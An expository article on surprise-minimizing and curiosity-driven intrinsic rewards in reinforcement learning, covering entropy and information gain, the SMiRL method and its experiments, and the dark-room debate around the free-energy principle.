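# Surprise-minimizing and curiosity-driven agents in reinforcement learning

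## The two kinds of reward and the terms needed to compare them

Surprise-minimizing and curiosity-driven agents are reinforcement learning programs that learn from a reward they compute themselves, based on how predictable their experience is. A surprise-minimizing agent gets more reward for situations to which its model of recent experience assigns high probability. Curiosity-driven agents are rewarded more when their model predicts badly or, in some versions, when the model improves. Researchers use such rewards mostly for tasks that give little or no feedback, such as a video game that awards its first point only after hundreds of correct moves.

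Reinforcement learning itself is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action; the environment moves to a next state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, in general a probability for every action in every state. One run from a starting state to an end, such as a lost game or a time limit, is an episode. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes it in the usual form:

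$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent considers only the next reward, while near 1 it will accept a low reward now to get higher rewards much later. For example, a surprise-minimizing agent may have to go through something surprising to reach a predictable state, and a curiosity-driven agent may have to cross familiar ground to reach something new.

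In most of reinforcement learning a programmer writes the reward to express a task. An intrinsic reward has a different origin. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a reward computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden properties of the environment. Often the agent gets both kinds, and Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the total as

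$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \eta_t\, r_t^{\text{intrinsic}}.$$

The designer can shrink the weight $\eta_t$ on the intrinsic reward as training goes on. If the intrinsic reward never fades, the agent ends up optimizing something other than the task. Some researchers drop the task reward altogether and train the agent on the intrinsic reward alone, which shows more clearly what that reward encourages.

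### Surprise and entropy

Both families need a model, meaning a probability distribution that the agent fits to its data. The surprise of an event $x$ is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

$$\text{surprise}(x) = -\log_2 p(x).$$

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event has a surprise of 0 bits if the model assigned it probability 1, 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, and 3 bits if it was 1/8. Many curiosity agents instead use the distance between the predicted and actual next states. If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centered on the predicted state, squared distance and surprise rank outcomes identically.

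Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, taken over its own outcomes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

In Belikov's examples, ten equally likely outcomes have an entropy of about 3.32 bits, and an agent in the middle of a small grid that steps up, down, left or right with equal probability has 2 bits of entropy over its next position. State entropy applies the same formula to the states a policy visits, so it is high for an agent that wanders and low for one that stays put.

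Average surprise equals entropy only if the model is right. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but an agent whose model gives heads a 90% probability will average about 1.74 bits of surprise per toss. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model is from the true distribution. So surprise can be high because the world is random or because the model is bad.

This difference already caused difficulty in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam and Sastry, 2017), which brought surprise into the field. Achiam and Sastry wanted to reward the agent for the divergence alone, so that it would go wherever its model was still wrong. But computing the divergence requires the true transition probabilities, and an agent that had those would have nothing left to explore. They therefore dropped the environment's entropy, which they could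 not compute, and kept the plain surprise, arguing that this is reasonable when the entropy is small and the model is still far from the truth. They recognized that once the model is correct, the only reward left comes from the environment's own randomness, which gives the agent an incentive to seek the noisiest transitions. They answered that the agent should have found the task reward long before then.

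### What experience can remove and what it cannot

Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more experience would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. This distinction is older than its use in curiosity rewards. For example, *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) separated the two in neural networks that keep a probability distribution over their weights. It used the separation to choose which data to collect and to distinguish the risk from a wrong model from the risk due to noise in the environment.

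One identity ties the two together. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown dynamics of the environment, that is, the rule that turns a state $s$ and an action $a$ into a next state $S'$, and let $D$ be the data collected so far. For a given $s$, $a$ and $D$, the identity that Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, build on is, in short form,

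$$I(S';\theta) = H(S') - H(S' \mid \theta).$$

The left side is the expected information gain, which is how much the agent should expect its uncertainty about the dynamics to shrink when it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and observes the outcome. The first term on the right is the entropy of the agent's prediction, which measures its total uncertainty about the outcome, including the part due to not knowing the dynamics. The second term is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the true dynamics, averaged over the dynamics it still considers possible. Subtracting this aleatoric uncertainty from the total leaves the epistemic uncertainty. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) interprets the formula the same way.

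Mutual information, $I$, is symmetric, so the next state provides exactly as much information about the rules as the rules provide about the next state. An agent can therefore calculate $I$ from two entropies of the next state. This helps in practice because an agent can more easily estimate the spread of its predictions than the spread of its beliefs about every possible set of rules.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that, for a model that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, expected surprise equals expected information gain plus aleatoric entropy. An agent rewarded for surprise, or prediction error, is therefore rewarded for noise as well as for learning.

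### A wall, a television and a lever

Suppose an agent in a room can attend to a blank wall, a television or a lever. The wall never changes. The television shows one of eight images at each step, drawn at random with equal probability, and the agent already knows this. The lever lights a lamp that is always the same colour, either red or green, but the agent does not know which and considers both equally likely. To compare the rewards, assume every agent uses the same model, which predicts the next observation from the agent's choice.

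| Choice | Entropy of the prediction | Entropy left if the dynamics were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Television | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Lever, first pull | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Lever, every later pull | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A surprise-minimizer, whose reward is minus the surprise, does best at the wall. Over ten steps, its total reward is zero there and about -30 bits in front of the television. Pulling the lever gives it a reward of -1 bit once, after which the lamp is as predictable as the wall. A prediction-error agent gets the same rewards with the sign reversed, so it stays at the television and earns 3 bits a step until the episode ends. An agent rewarded for information gain pulls the lever once. After that, all three choices give it zero reward, so it has no reason to prefer any of them.

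Now suppose a loose contact makes the lamp show the wrong colour one time in ten. The first pull still has 1 bit of predictive entropy, but 0.47 bits would remain even if the agent knew the wiring, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. On the second pull, the predictive entropy is 0.68 bits and the expected gain falls to 0.21 bits. With further pulls the gain goes to zero, while the average surprise levels off at 0.47 bits. Caron and colleagues prove more generally that information-gain bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain of the dynamics. Bonuses based on prediction error have no such guarantee when transitions are noisy.

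In the example, the agent gains no information from the television because it already knows the eight images and their odds. A new agent would have to learn these, so at first it would gain some information from the television too. Belikov also points out that if an agent is rewarded for learning the hidden state of the world, rather than its fixed rules, a fair die gives the full reward of about 2.6 bits on every throw, since each throw has a new result to find out. Information gain resists noise when it concerns something that stays the same from one observation to the next.

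Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a similar result for a slightly richer machine. Its alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off, or plays with it, which keeps a display of digits and randomly coloured symbols running. The rule behind the display is known and doesn't depend on the alarm. With the paper's probabilities, the first observation has 2 bits of entropy either way, but one of the inspecting agent's bits tells it whether the alarm will ever ring, while both of the playing agent's bits are noise. The running display then adds another bit of surprise with each update. For every discount factor below 1, the policies that maximize discounted surprise are exactly those that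 skip the inspection, and the policies that maximize discounted information gain inspect. These results describe optimal policies, which an agent in training may never find.

### Why the rewards are not exact opposites

A surprise-minimizing agent and a prediction-error agent can be built as exact opposites. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) fits one model of the states visited in an episode and rewards one agent with $\log p(s)$ and another with $-\log p(s)$, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Most published methods, however, differ by more than the sign of the reward, because they measure surprise differently.

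The two kinds of reward can measure surprise about different things. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the best-known surprise-minimizing method, models which states occur and gives a reward of $\log p(s)$. Achiam and Sastry's prediction-error agent models which state follows a given state and action, and its reward is $-\log P(s' \mid s,a)$. One kind of surprise can be high while the other is zero. If a robot patrols eight rooms in a fixed order, spending an eighth of its time in each, its average surprise per step is 3 bits under a model of states but 0 under a model of transitions, because the next room is always predictable. If the robot instead stays in one room with a lamp that is on or off at random at each step, the average is 1 bit under both models. By the lamp, the surprise-minimizer loses 1 bit per step instead of 3, and the prediction-error agent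 gains 1 bit instead of 0, so both rewards favor the lamp even though they are supposed to encourage opposite behavior.

Belikov explains that, in general, the entropy of the next state equals its entropy given the present state plus the mutual information between the two states. State entropy can therefore never be lower than transition entropy, and it can be much higher when an agent moves predictably among many states.

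Some curiosity rewards depend on the state rather than the transition. They reward novelty, meaning how rarely the agent has visited a state, whether or not the state was hard to predict. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) computes novelty and surprise separately for agents that learn from images. Its novelty score is a network's error in reconstructing the current image after compressing it, and its surprise score is the error in predicting the next compressed state. The method adds the two scores.

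The other difference is how much past experience surprise is measured against. Berseth and colleagues fit their model of states to the current episode and start again at the next. (When the agent learns from images, the network that compresses them carries over between episodes, but the distribution over compressed states does not.) Achiam and Sastry train their model on a memory of past transitions that persists from one round of training to the next. An agent with the long memory that pulls the lever in its first episode will find the lamp unremarkable by its ten-thousandth. With a model that starts empty, the lamp is unfamiliar again in every episode. The short memory also lets the agent make a place familiar quickly, because a few dozen steps in one spot are enough to make it the most likely place in the model, whereas they would hardly change a model trained on the whole past.

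Together, these differences mean that an agent can do fairly well by both standards if, in each episode, it goes to a corner it has never visited in training and stays there.

### Where control comes in

None of the three choices in the room required the agent to change much. At the wall, it avoids surprise by looking away from the television, which keeps flickering. At the television, it is constantly surprised by images it cannot influence. The information-gain agent does act on the world, but once it has learned how to work the lamp, it has no reason to keep using it. Berseth and colleagues nevertheless propose surprise minimization as a way to learn useful skills, and their argument depends on the environment. If the television filled every view and its off switch were hard to reach, a surprise-minimizer could avoid surprise only by getting to the switch. They expect low surprise to require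 skill in unstable environments, which they define as those that keep producing surprising events even when the agent does nothing purposeful.

Curiosity can also require skill if nothing new happens in the environment until the agent does something difficult. In both cases the environment is responsible for much of the agent's behavior, so it is unclear how much the reward contributes. The question for both kinds of reward is whether, and in which environments, rewarding an agent for avoiding or seeking surprise leads it to control its environment, meaning that it makes what happens there depend on its own actions.

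## How an agent is rewarded for familiar states

Most later work on surprise-avoiding agents starts from SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning). Berseth and colleagues released the paper in 2019 with "dynamic environments" in the title, and had changed this to "unstable environments" by the time they presented it as a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021.

Berseth and colleagues begin their argument with living things, which stay alive by keeping the conditions around them within narrow limits despite weather, predators and decay. People build houses for this reason. Building one is disruptive and full of unfamiliar situations, but the finished house provides much the same conditions every day. The researchers wanted to know whether a program rewarded only for familiar conditions would learn skills of this kind.

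### From low entropy to a reward

The quantity they set out to reduce is the state entropy at each step, summed over the episode. Let $d_t$ be the distribution of the state at step $t$ under the agent's policy. Nobody can compute the entropy of $d_t$ exactly without knowing the environment, so SMiRL puts a model $p_\theta$ in its place, with parameters $\theta$ fitted to the states seen so far. As with the fair coin that an agent took for a loaded one, average surprise under a model is at least as large as the entropy:

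$$\sum_t H(d_t) = -\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\log d_t(s_t)\big] \;\le\; -\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)\big].$$

Pushing the right side down therefore lowers a ceiling on the entropy. And because the right side is minus a sum over steps, minimizing it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

The subscript $t-1$ means that the model scores each state before it has learned from it.

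The inequality holds for a model fixed before the episode begins, but SMiRL fits its model to the same episode that it scores, and this affects what the reward encourages. Suppose an agent starts each episode in one of eight rooms, picked at random, and never leaves. Over many episodes, the state at any given step has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or about 2.08 nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), which adds up to 208 over a hundred steps. But within a single episode, the model soon learns which room the agent is in. If the model starts with all eight rooms equally likely and then counts visits, the total surprise over the hundred steps is only about 24, far below the minimum of 208 that the inequality would imply. Strictly, then, SMiRL puts an upper bound on how unpredictable each state is given the episode so far. An agent can earn a high reward in a different place every episode, as long as it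 stays there.

### One episode, step by step

At the start of an episode, the data set $D$ holds only the initial state. At every step, the program fits the model to $D$, the policy picks an action, and the environment returns the next state. The agent's reward is the log-probability of that state under the model just fitted. The program then adds the state to $D$. After the episode, it updates the policy and discards $D$. Any standard learning algorithm can perform the update. Berseth and colleagues used deep Q-learning for the video games and TRPO for simulated robots. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, while TRPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

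The models themselves are simple. A Tetris board is a grid of squares that are either full or empty, so SMiRL keeps, for each square $i$, the fraction $\theta_i$ of states so far in which that square was full. With $s_i = 1$ for a full square and 0 for an empty one, the reward is

$$r(s) = \sum_i \big[ s_i \log \theta_i + (1 - s_i)\log(1-\theta_i) \big].$$

A square that has been full half the time costs about 0.69 at the next step whether it is full or empty. Forty such squares would cost nearly 28 a step, while squares that always stay empty cost almost nothing. (Taken literally, the formula gives minus infinity the first time a block lands on a square that was always empty before, so a program has to keep $\theta_i$ slightly away from 0 and 1.)

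For images and robot joints, SMiRL fits a separate bell curve to each dimension of the observation, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Up to a constant, the reward becomes

$$r(s) = -\sum_i \Big( \tfrac{1}{2} z_i^2 + \log \sigma_i \Big), \qquad z_i = \frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The agent loses reward when an observation is far from the episode's average and gains reward when observations have varied little over the whole episode. As $\sigma_i$ shrinks, $-\log \sigma_i$ grows without limit, so an almost motionless scene can bring a large positive reward.

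In Tetris the reward can never be positive, so if dying ended the episode, the best policy would be to die at once. To prevent this, Berseth and colleagues made the board empty when the blocks reach the top, while the episode continues and the data set keeps growing. For Doom they used "god mode", a setting that makes the player invulnerable. The agent therefore avoids dying only if dying leads to more varied states than staying alive does.

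### Shutting the window

A small example shows when an agent gets more reward by acting. A room has a draught that is on or off at random at each step until someone shuts the window, after which it is always off. The agent's model counts how often the draught has been on and off and adds one to each count. After $n$ steps, $k$ of them without a draught, the model gives "off" a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for the next step.

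Suppose that the window is shut from the start and the draught stays off for ten steps. The probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, and their product is 1/11, so the total reward is $-\ln 11$, about $-2.40$. Now suppose the window stays open and the draught is on for five steps and off for five. Whatever the order, the product is

$$\frac{5!\,5!}{11!} = \frac{1}{2772},$$

and the total reward is $-\ln 2772$, about $-7.93$. The difference is about 5.5. If shutting the window means crossing an unfamiliar part of the room, the agent comes out ahead only if the extra surprise on the way costs less than 5.5. (An even split is the most expensive outcome. Averaged over all the sequences that a fair coin could produce, the difference is about 5.1.)

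Shutting the window reduces surprise much more in a longer episode. Over a hundred steps, total surprise is $\ln 101$, about 4.6, if the draught is always off, and about 71.4 if it is on for fifty steps and off for fifty. The agent could then accept nearly 67 of extra surprise to reach the window. Once the model has settled, each step adds about 0.69 with the window open and almost nothing with it shut, so the gain from shutting it is roughly proportional to the time left. Discounting reduces this gain, since the extra surprise of reaching the window comes at once and most of the benefit comes later.

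Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, distinguishes two ways for an agent to raise its reward. It can go to states that are already familiar, or to states that will change the model so that later states become familiar. He attributes the more complex behavior to the second. Shutting the window is an example, because the agent has to go through something unfamiliar to reach the calm that follows.

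### Why the policy must see the model

An ordinary policy chooses actions based on the state, which standard reinforcement learning assumes contains everything relevant to future rewards. Under SMiRL, the environment's state alone isn't enough, because the reward also depends on earlier states. For example, if the draught is off at step five and has been off every time, another "off" gives a reward of $-\ln(7/6)$, about −0.15. If it has been off once and on four times, another "off" gives $-\ln(7/2)$, about −1.25. A policy given only "the draught is off" would have to treat these cases the same way, so SMiRL also gives the policy $\theta_t$, the current parameters of the model.

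The agent also needs the time step, because $\theta_t$ stores fractions without the number of observations behind them. Suppose the draught has been on exactly half the time and the agent is about to shut the window. If that half comes from two steps, the next ten quiet steps will produce a total surprise of 3.26, because a few observations are enough to shift the model's estimate. If it comes from a hundred steps, the total will be 6.53. When the agent is given the state, $\theta_t$ and $t$ together, it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem again. Berseth and colleagues point out that the rule for updating $\theta$ is deterministic and never changes during training, so the usual convergence results for reinforcement learning apply to the enlarged problem.

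An agent can also head for calm states it has not yet experienced in the current episode. Its model of familiar states starts empty each episode, but its policy keeps what it has learned over thousands of episodes, including where calm states usually are.

### Learning what to notice in images

A separate bell curve for every pixel describes a complicated scene poorly. A small shift of the camera changes many pixels, and each change adds separately to the measured surprise. Berseth and colleagues therefore built a variant of SMiRL with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other reconstructs the image from that list. This variant fits its bell curves to the compressed numbers.

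The autoencoder carries over between episodes because it needs far more data than one episode provides. The policy sees only the means and standard deviations of the compressed numbers, not the autoencoder itself. The same image can therefore earn a different reward later in training, after the autoencoder has changed, which breaks the argument above. Berseth and colleagues accept this, noting that many curiosity rewards also drift during training. They found that the learned features sped up learning in most of the tasks where they tried them.

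### Tetris, Doom and a falling robot

In their main experiments, Berseth and colleagues trained agents only on the reward for low surprise, then scored them on a task the agents had been given no information about. The exception was DefendTheLine, where they added the low-surprise reward to a task reward.

| Environment | What happens to a passive agent | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
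| Tetris | Pieces pile up to the top of the board | Rows cleared, and how often the board filled up |
| TakeCover (Doom) | Enemies hit it with fireballs | Hits taken |
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | Enemies advance and attack | Time survived |
| HauntedHouse | Enemies chase it through a building | Surprise over the episode |
| Cliff | Its own forward speed carries it toward the edge | Share of episodes with a fall |
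| Treadmill | The belt carries it backward | Share of episodes with a fall |
| Pedestal | Random pushes and thrown boxes knock it off | Share of episodes with a fall |

The SMiRL paper compares its method with two curiosity methods. ICM, the intrinsic curiosity module, rewards an agent for transitions that the agent predicts badly. RND, random network distillation, rewards it for observations on which it cannot yet predict the output of a fixed random network. For the games, the paper also includes an agent trained on the true task reward, to show how well the same learning algorithm could do when given the goal.

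The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces of three squares each. The agent saw the board and the shape of the next piece, and chose a column and an orientation. An episode lasted at most 100 pieces. Since each piece adds three squares and a full row removes four, even perfect play clears at most 75 rows. After 2,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and no longer let the board fill up, matching the agent trained on the task reward. As training went on, the curiosity agents built more and more varied patterns of blocks, which their reward encourages, and cleared fewer rows.

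The model's parameters show why SMiRL rewards clearing rows. As an episode goes on, the model comes to assign a high probability to blocks only in the bottom row, so a taller pile is surprising in many squares at once. Hugessen and colleagues later repeated the Tetris experiment with longer episodes of 200 steps (Berseth is a coauthor, so this isn't an independent replication). They found that the surprise-minimizing agent again learned to survive, and that it learned better than the agent trained on the task reward. Their task reward was $-100$ for losing and 0 at every other step, so it gave the agent very little information about whether an early move was good, whereas the surprise reward changes with every piece.

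TakeCover is a first-person game in which the agent moves only left or right to dodge fireballs thrown by distant enemies. The policy received the last four frames in grey, and the density model received a single frame shrunk to 10 by 13 pixels. Berseth and colleagues report that the SMiRL agent learned to dodge almost as well as the agent trained on the task reward, and that adding the autoencoder improved its performance further. The two curiosity agents again got worse during training. A fireball that explodes in the player's face changes nearly the whole image, so in this game taking damage also produces the least familiar images.

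In the robot tasks, the agent controlled a simulated humanoid that moves in a single plane by setting target positions for its joints. In Cliff, it began each episode at the edge in a random pose, moving forward at 1 meter per second, and learned to brace itself against the ground and stop. On the treadmill, which moved backward at 1 meter per second, it learned to jump forward, which kept it on longer. On the pedestal, it learned to keep its balance while boxes flew at it. The curiosity agents jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, because there are many more ways to fall than to stand.

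In the early version of the work, Berseth and colleagues trained each method with 5 random seeds on the games and 3 on the robot tasks. For the published version, they used 6 or 12. That is a reasonable number for this field, and the differences between SMiRL and the curiosity agents are mostly in direction, not just in size, so they are unlikely to be due to luck in training.

### HauntedHouse and early surprise

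None of these tasks clearly shows that an agent will go through surprise on purpose. HauntedHouse tests this. The agent starts on the left of a map, sees only its surroundings, and is chased by enemies. On the right is a room that the enemies cannot enter. The agent reaches it along hallways and through doors whose positions change every episode. Searching for the doors is more surprising than staying near the start, at least for a while.

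The trained agent searched for the doors. Berseth and colleagues plotted its surprise over time and found that it was higher early in the episode and much lower in the safe room. As in the window example, but over a longer walk, the agent went through more surprising states to reach calmer ones, so a surprise-minimizer does not always take the calmest next step.

Still, an agent may not find the best policy. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not inherently encourage exploration any more than other reward functions do. An agent that never reaches the safe room in training cannot learn that the trip is worthwhile.

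### Adding curiosity, and adding SMiRL to a task

One remedy is to add ICM's curiosity reward. It doesn't cancel out SMiRL's reward, because it depends on transitions while SMiRL's depends on states. On the treadmill, SMiRL alone had trouble producing a walking gait. With ICM added, the agent learned a better gait and stayed on longer. On the pedestal, the combined agent learned faster but ended up about as good as SMiRL alone. The curiosity reward worked poorly by itself in both tasks, which suggests that it helps by widening the range of behavior that the surprise reward can reinforce.

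Berseth and colleagues also added SMiRL's reward to a task reward, weighted so that the two terms were similar in size. In DefendTheLine, the agent has limited ammunition to shoot advancing enemies and gets one point of task reward for every step it survives. It learned substantially faster with SMiRL added than with ICM or RND. In a walking task that gave the highest reward when a humanoid moved at exactly 1 meter per second, adding SMiRL reduced falls during training and raised the task reward. Berseth and colleagues see this as a general-purpose aversion to risk. Because a car can crash in many more ways than it can drive safely, an agent that avoids unusual states will tend to avoid crashes without anyone having to list them.

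Berseth and colleagues also found a simple way to choose which states the agent treats as familiar. The data set normally begins with just the initial state, but if a researcher adds other states beforehand, the agent treats them as familiar from the first step. When they filled it with a picture of a Tetris board in a box or checkerboard pattern, the agent tried to place its pieces to match. In the walking task they added eight example walks of 256 steps each, which reduced falls further. These examples carry information about the task, so using them departs somewhat from the method's original idea.

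### Energy prices and a robot predator

Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, tried the combined reward on a practical problem in simulation. A controller sets hourly electricity prices for office workers, who shift their consumption to cheaper hours, to keep the building's energy bill low. Each step is one day, and the state is the workers' hour-by-hour consumption, so minimizing surprise means getting them to use energy in much the same way from day to day.

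With a weight of about 0.12 on the surprise reward, the controller reached its final performance after roughly 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the surprise reward, and the final energy reward was the same. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference. At 0.25 and above, the controller did worse than the baseline and settled on an inferior policy, which Arnold and colleagues take as a hint that too much surprise minimization hinders exploration. Their error bands show variation between steps, not between separate training runs, so the twofold speedup is less certain than it looks. The controller also pushed consumption into sharp peaks right beside the expensive hours, which would be bad for a power grid if many buildings did the same. The workers' behavior was very regular from day to day, and the added reward depended only on regularity.

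*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared real mice with reinforcement learning agents in an arena where a robot chases the mouse and punishes it with a puff of air. Mice reached their water reward in 86% of runs and the agents in about 80%, but the mice paused near the entrance before going in on about 28% of runs, and the standard agents never did. Adding a reward for avoiding surprise did not make the agents more cautious, although Han and colleagues had expected it to. The agents took slightly more varied routes but still did not wait at the entrance, and the reward seemed to cancel some of the benefit of another method that made agents learn more from being caught.

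Their explanation is that the reward penalizes all surprising transitions alike, including the move from a dangerous place to a safe one. This seems plausible, but the test is weaker evidence about SMiRL than it first appears. Han and colleagues found the density of states too computationally demanding to estimate, so they used a learned model's error in predicting the next compressed state instead. (The formula they print for the reward has the wrong sign and would favor unlikely states, though the text describes a penalty.) They therefore penalized unpredictable transitions, using a model that keeps learning throughout training, whereas SMiRL penalizes states that are unusual for the current episode. An agent that dashes through the arena along the same route each time can make its transitions quite predictable. They eventually succeeded by penalizing states in which the estimated values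 of different actions vary widely, together with the heavier weight on being caught. Agents trained that way paused in about 32% of runs.

### The entropy gap

The published version of the SMiRL paper offers a measure of how much there is to control in an environment, which helps predict whether SMiRL will produce anything useful there. This measure, the entropy gap, is the state entropy that a trained SMiRL agent reaches minus that of a random policy. A strongly negative gap means that the trained agent's experience is much more orderly than a random agent's. Berseth and colleagues report a gap of $-11.9$ for Tetris and $-43.1$ for DefendTheLine.

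These two numbers are on different scales because the total entropy is a sum over separate distributions for each square or pixel, and the shrunken Doom image has 130 pixels while the Tetris board has 40 squares. The sum also overstates the true entropy when pixels change together. We can reasonably use the measure to judge whether the gap in a given environment is large or close to zero. If it is close to zero, either random behavior is already about as orderly as possible or the agent's actions make little difference, and in both cases the agent can learn little from the surprise reward.

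Atari games are a good test because nobody designed them with surprise in mind. Hugessen and colleagues used five simplified Atari games and, separately, the original version of Freeway. In the simplified Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, an agent trained on the game's score had about the same state entropy as a random agent. Good and bad play would therefore earn about the same entropy-based reward, so there is no reason to expect that maximizing or minimizing entropy would improve the score. In the original Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the surprise-minimizing agent scored zero, while an agent rewarded for surprise did nearly as well as the best agent trained without the score.

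Freeway also shows the limits of the entropy gap. A random policy creates variety by moving, so an agent can get below the random policy's entropy by standing still, even in an environment where nothing else happens. Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-minimizer did this in a static maze, although the reduction was fairly small. A negative gap therefore doesn't show whether the agent calmed its environment or only moved less. Measuring the gap also requires training the agent first.

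### How far the environments suited the method

Berseth and colleagues explain their choice of environments somewhat differently in the early and published versions of their paper. In the early version, they say they did not choose the environments only because they suit SMiRL. They argue that the usual benchmarks are unrealistically static, since nothing changes unless the agent changes it, while the real world is full of wind, other agents and things that break. In the published version, they say outright that they selected environments for being unstable.

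I think it matters more that the test environments shared other properties besides instability. A flickering television that is visible from everywhere in a room and can't be turned off is also unstable, but SMiRL would teach an agent nothing there. In Tetris, Doom and the robot tasks, the agent could do something about the disturbance. The scores also counted the kind of event that the reward penalizes, such as a full board, an explosion or a fall. So it is not very surprising that SMiRL did well and the curiosity methods did badly. The comparison supports the claim that surprise minimization can produce skill without a task reward, but it is little evidence about which kind of reward would do better in an environment picked at random.

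Furutanpey and Dustdar make a similar criticism, arguing that SMiRL avoids becoming inactive only because its environments change on their own and its authors limit it to unstable settings. Berseth and colleagues had in effect conceded this from the beginning, writing that SMiRL uses disruptions to produce meaningful behavior and that without them the agent could keep its surroundings stable by doing nothing.

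## Avoiding surprise without mastering anything

The idea that an agent could avoid surprise by doing nothing is older than SMiRL. Critics raised it as the dark-room problem against theories of the brain, in particular the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which inspired Berseth and colleagues. The principle holds that living things last by keeping their surprise low. (Free energy is an upper limit on surprise that is easier to compute.) The objection has four steps:

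1. An animal acts only to minimize its surprise over time.
2. In a dark, silent, empty room the same sensations arrive at every moment, so nothing there is surprising.
3. An animal that can reach such a room should therefore go in and stay.
4. Animals don't do this, and people find long stays in such rooms unbearable, so animals must act for other reasons too.

The argument needs all four steps to count against a theory of animals, but the first three are enough to create a problem for an engineer. The engineer wrote the agent's reward to minimize surprise, so an agent that settles in the dark room is working as designed.

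Hunger gets an animal out of a dark room only if the animal cares about something besides surprise, or if being hungry is itself surprising. The psychologists Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that hunger is predictable, just as the room is. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying with his eyes shut and easily forecasting his own hunger: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

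### Expectations that a creature is born with

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation. Friston distinguishes the entropy of the sensations themselves, $H(s)$, which is zero in the dark room, from $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprise of those sensations for a creature with model $m$. A creature whose model predicts a rich and changing environment finds unbroken darkness surprising and leaves. Cave animals evolved to predict caves, so they have no such reason to leave.

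Suppose a creature is born with a model equivalent to 97 past observations, 12 of each of eight outdoor scenes and one of darkness. Outdoors, where the eight scenes are equally likely, its surprise starts at about 3.0 bits per step. In the dark room it starts at 6.6 bits, even though the room has no entropy, so a surprise-minimizing creature should go outside.

But if the creature adds each new observation to its counts, then after twelve steps in the dark, darkness is less surprising than any single outdoor scene. Over a thousand steps, its total surprise would be about 465 bits in the dark and about 3,000 bits outdoors. If the inborn counts were a thousand times larger, darkness would still become less surprising than any outdoor scene, after just over 11,000 steps. So inborn expectations keep a creature out of the dark room permanently only if experience can't change them. This is plausible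 for some of what Friston includes in the model, such as the body itself. The wavelengths that an eye responds to amount to an assumption about the light around it, and no amount of time in the dark changes them.

### Whether this answer explains too much

Sun and Firestone grant that Friston's answer gives a surprise-minimizer a reason to leave, but they object that it could explain any behavior. They compare it with a dispute between the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behavior by reinforcement, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, and Chomsky replied that this either is false or applies to every possible behavior. In the same way, if people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, then they dance because they predict that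 they won't stay still.

Sun and Firestone also doubt that the predictions could be as fixed as the answer requires. Someone who always predicts "I drink when I'm thirsty" will still refuse water during a religious fast or if the water is unsafe. Adding an exception for each case turns the prediction into a description of whatever the person does.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that the predictions are systematically optimistic. The body predicts a healthy blood sugar level even during a famine, and the mismatch drives the search for food. The more confidence the brain attaches to a prediction (its precision), the more firmly the prediction resists the evidence. Some precision is inborn, and some comes from habit or from other people, so a hunger striker's convictions can temporarily outweigh the signals from the stomach. Van de Cruys and colleagues claim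 that the theory is testable because, once a researcher specifies an organism and its surroundings, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

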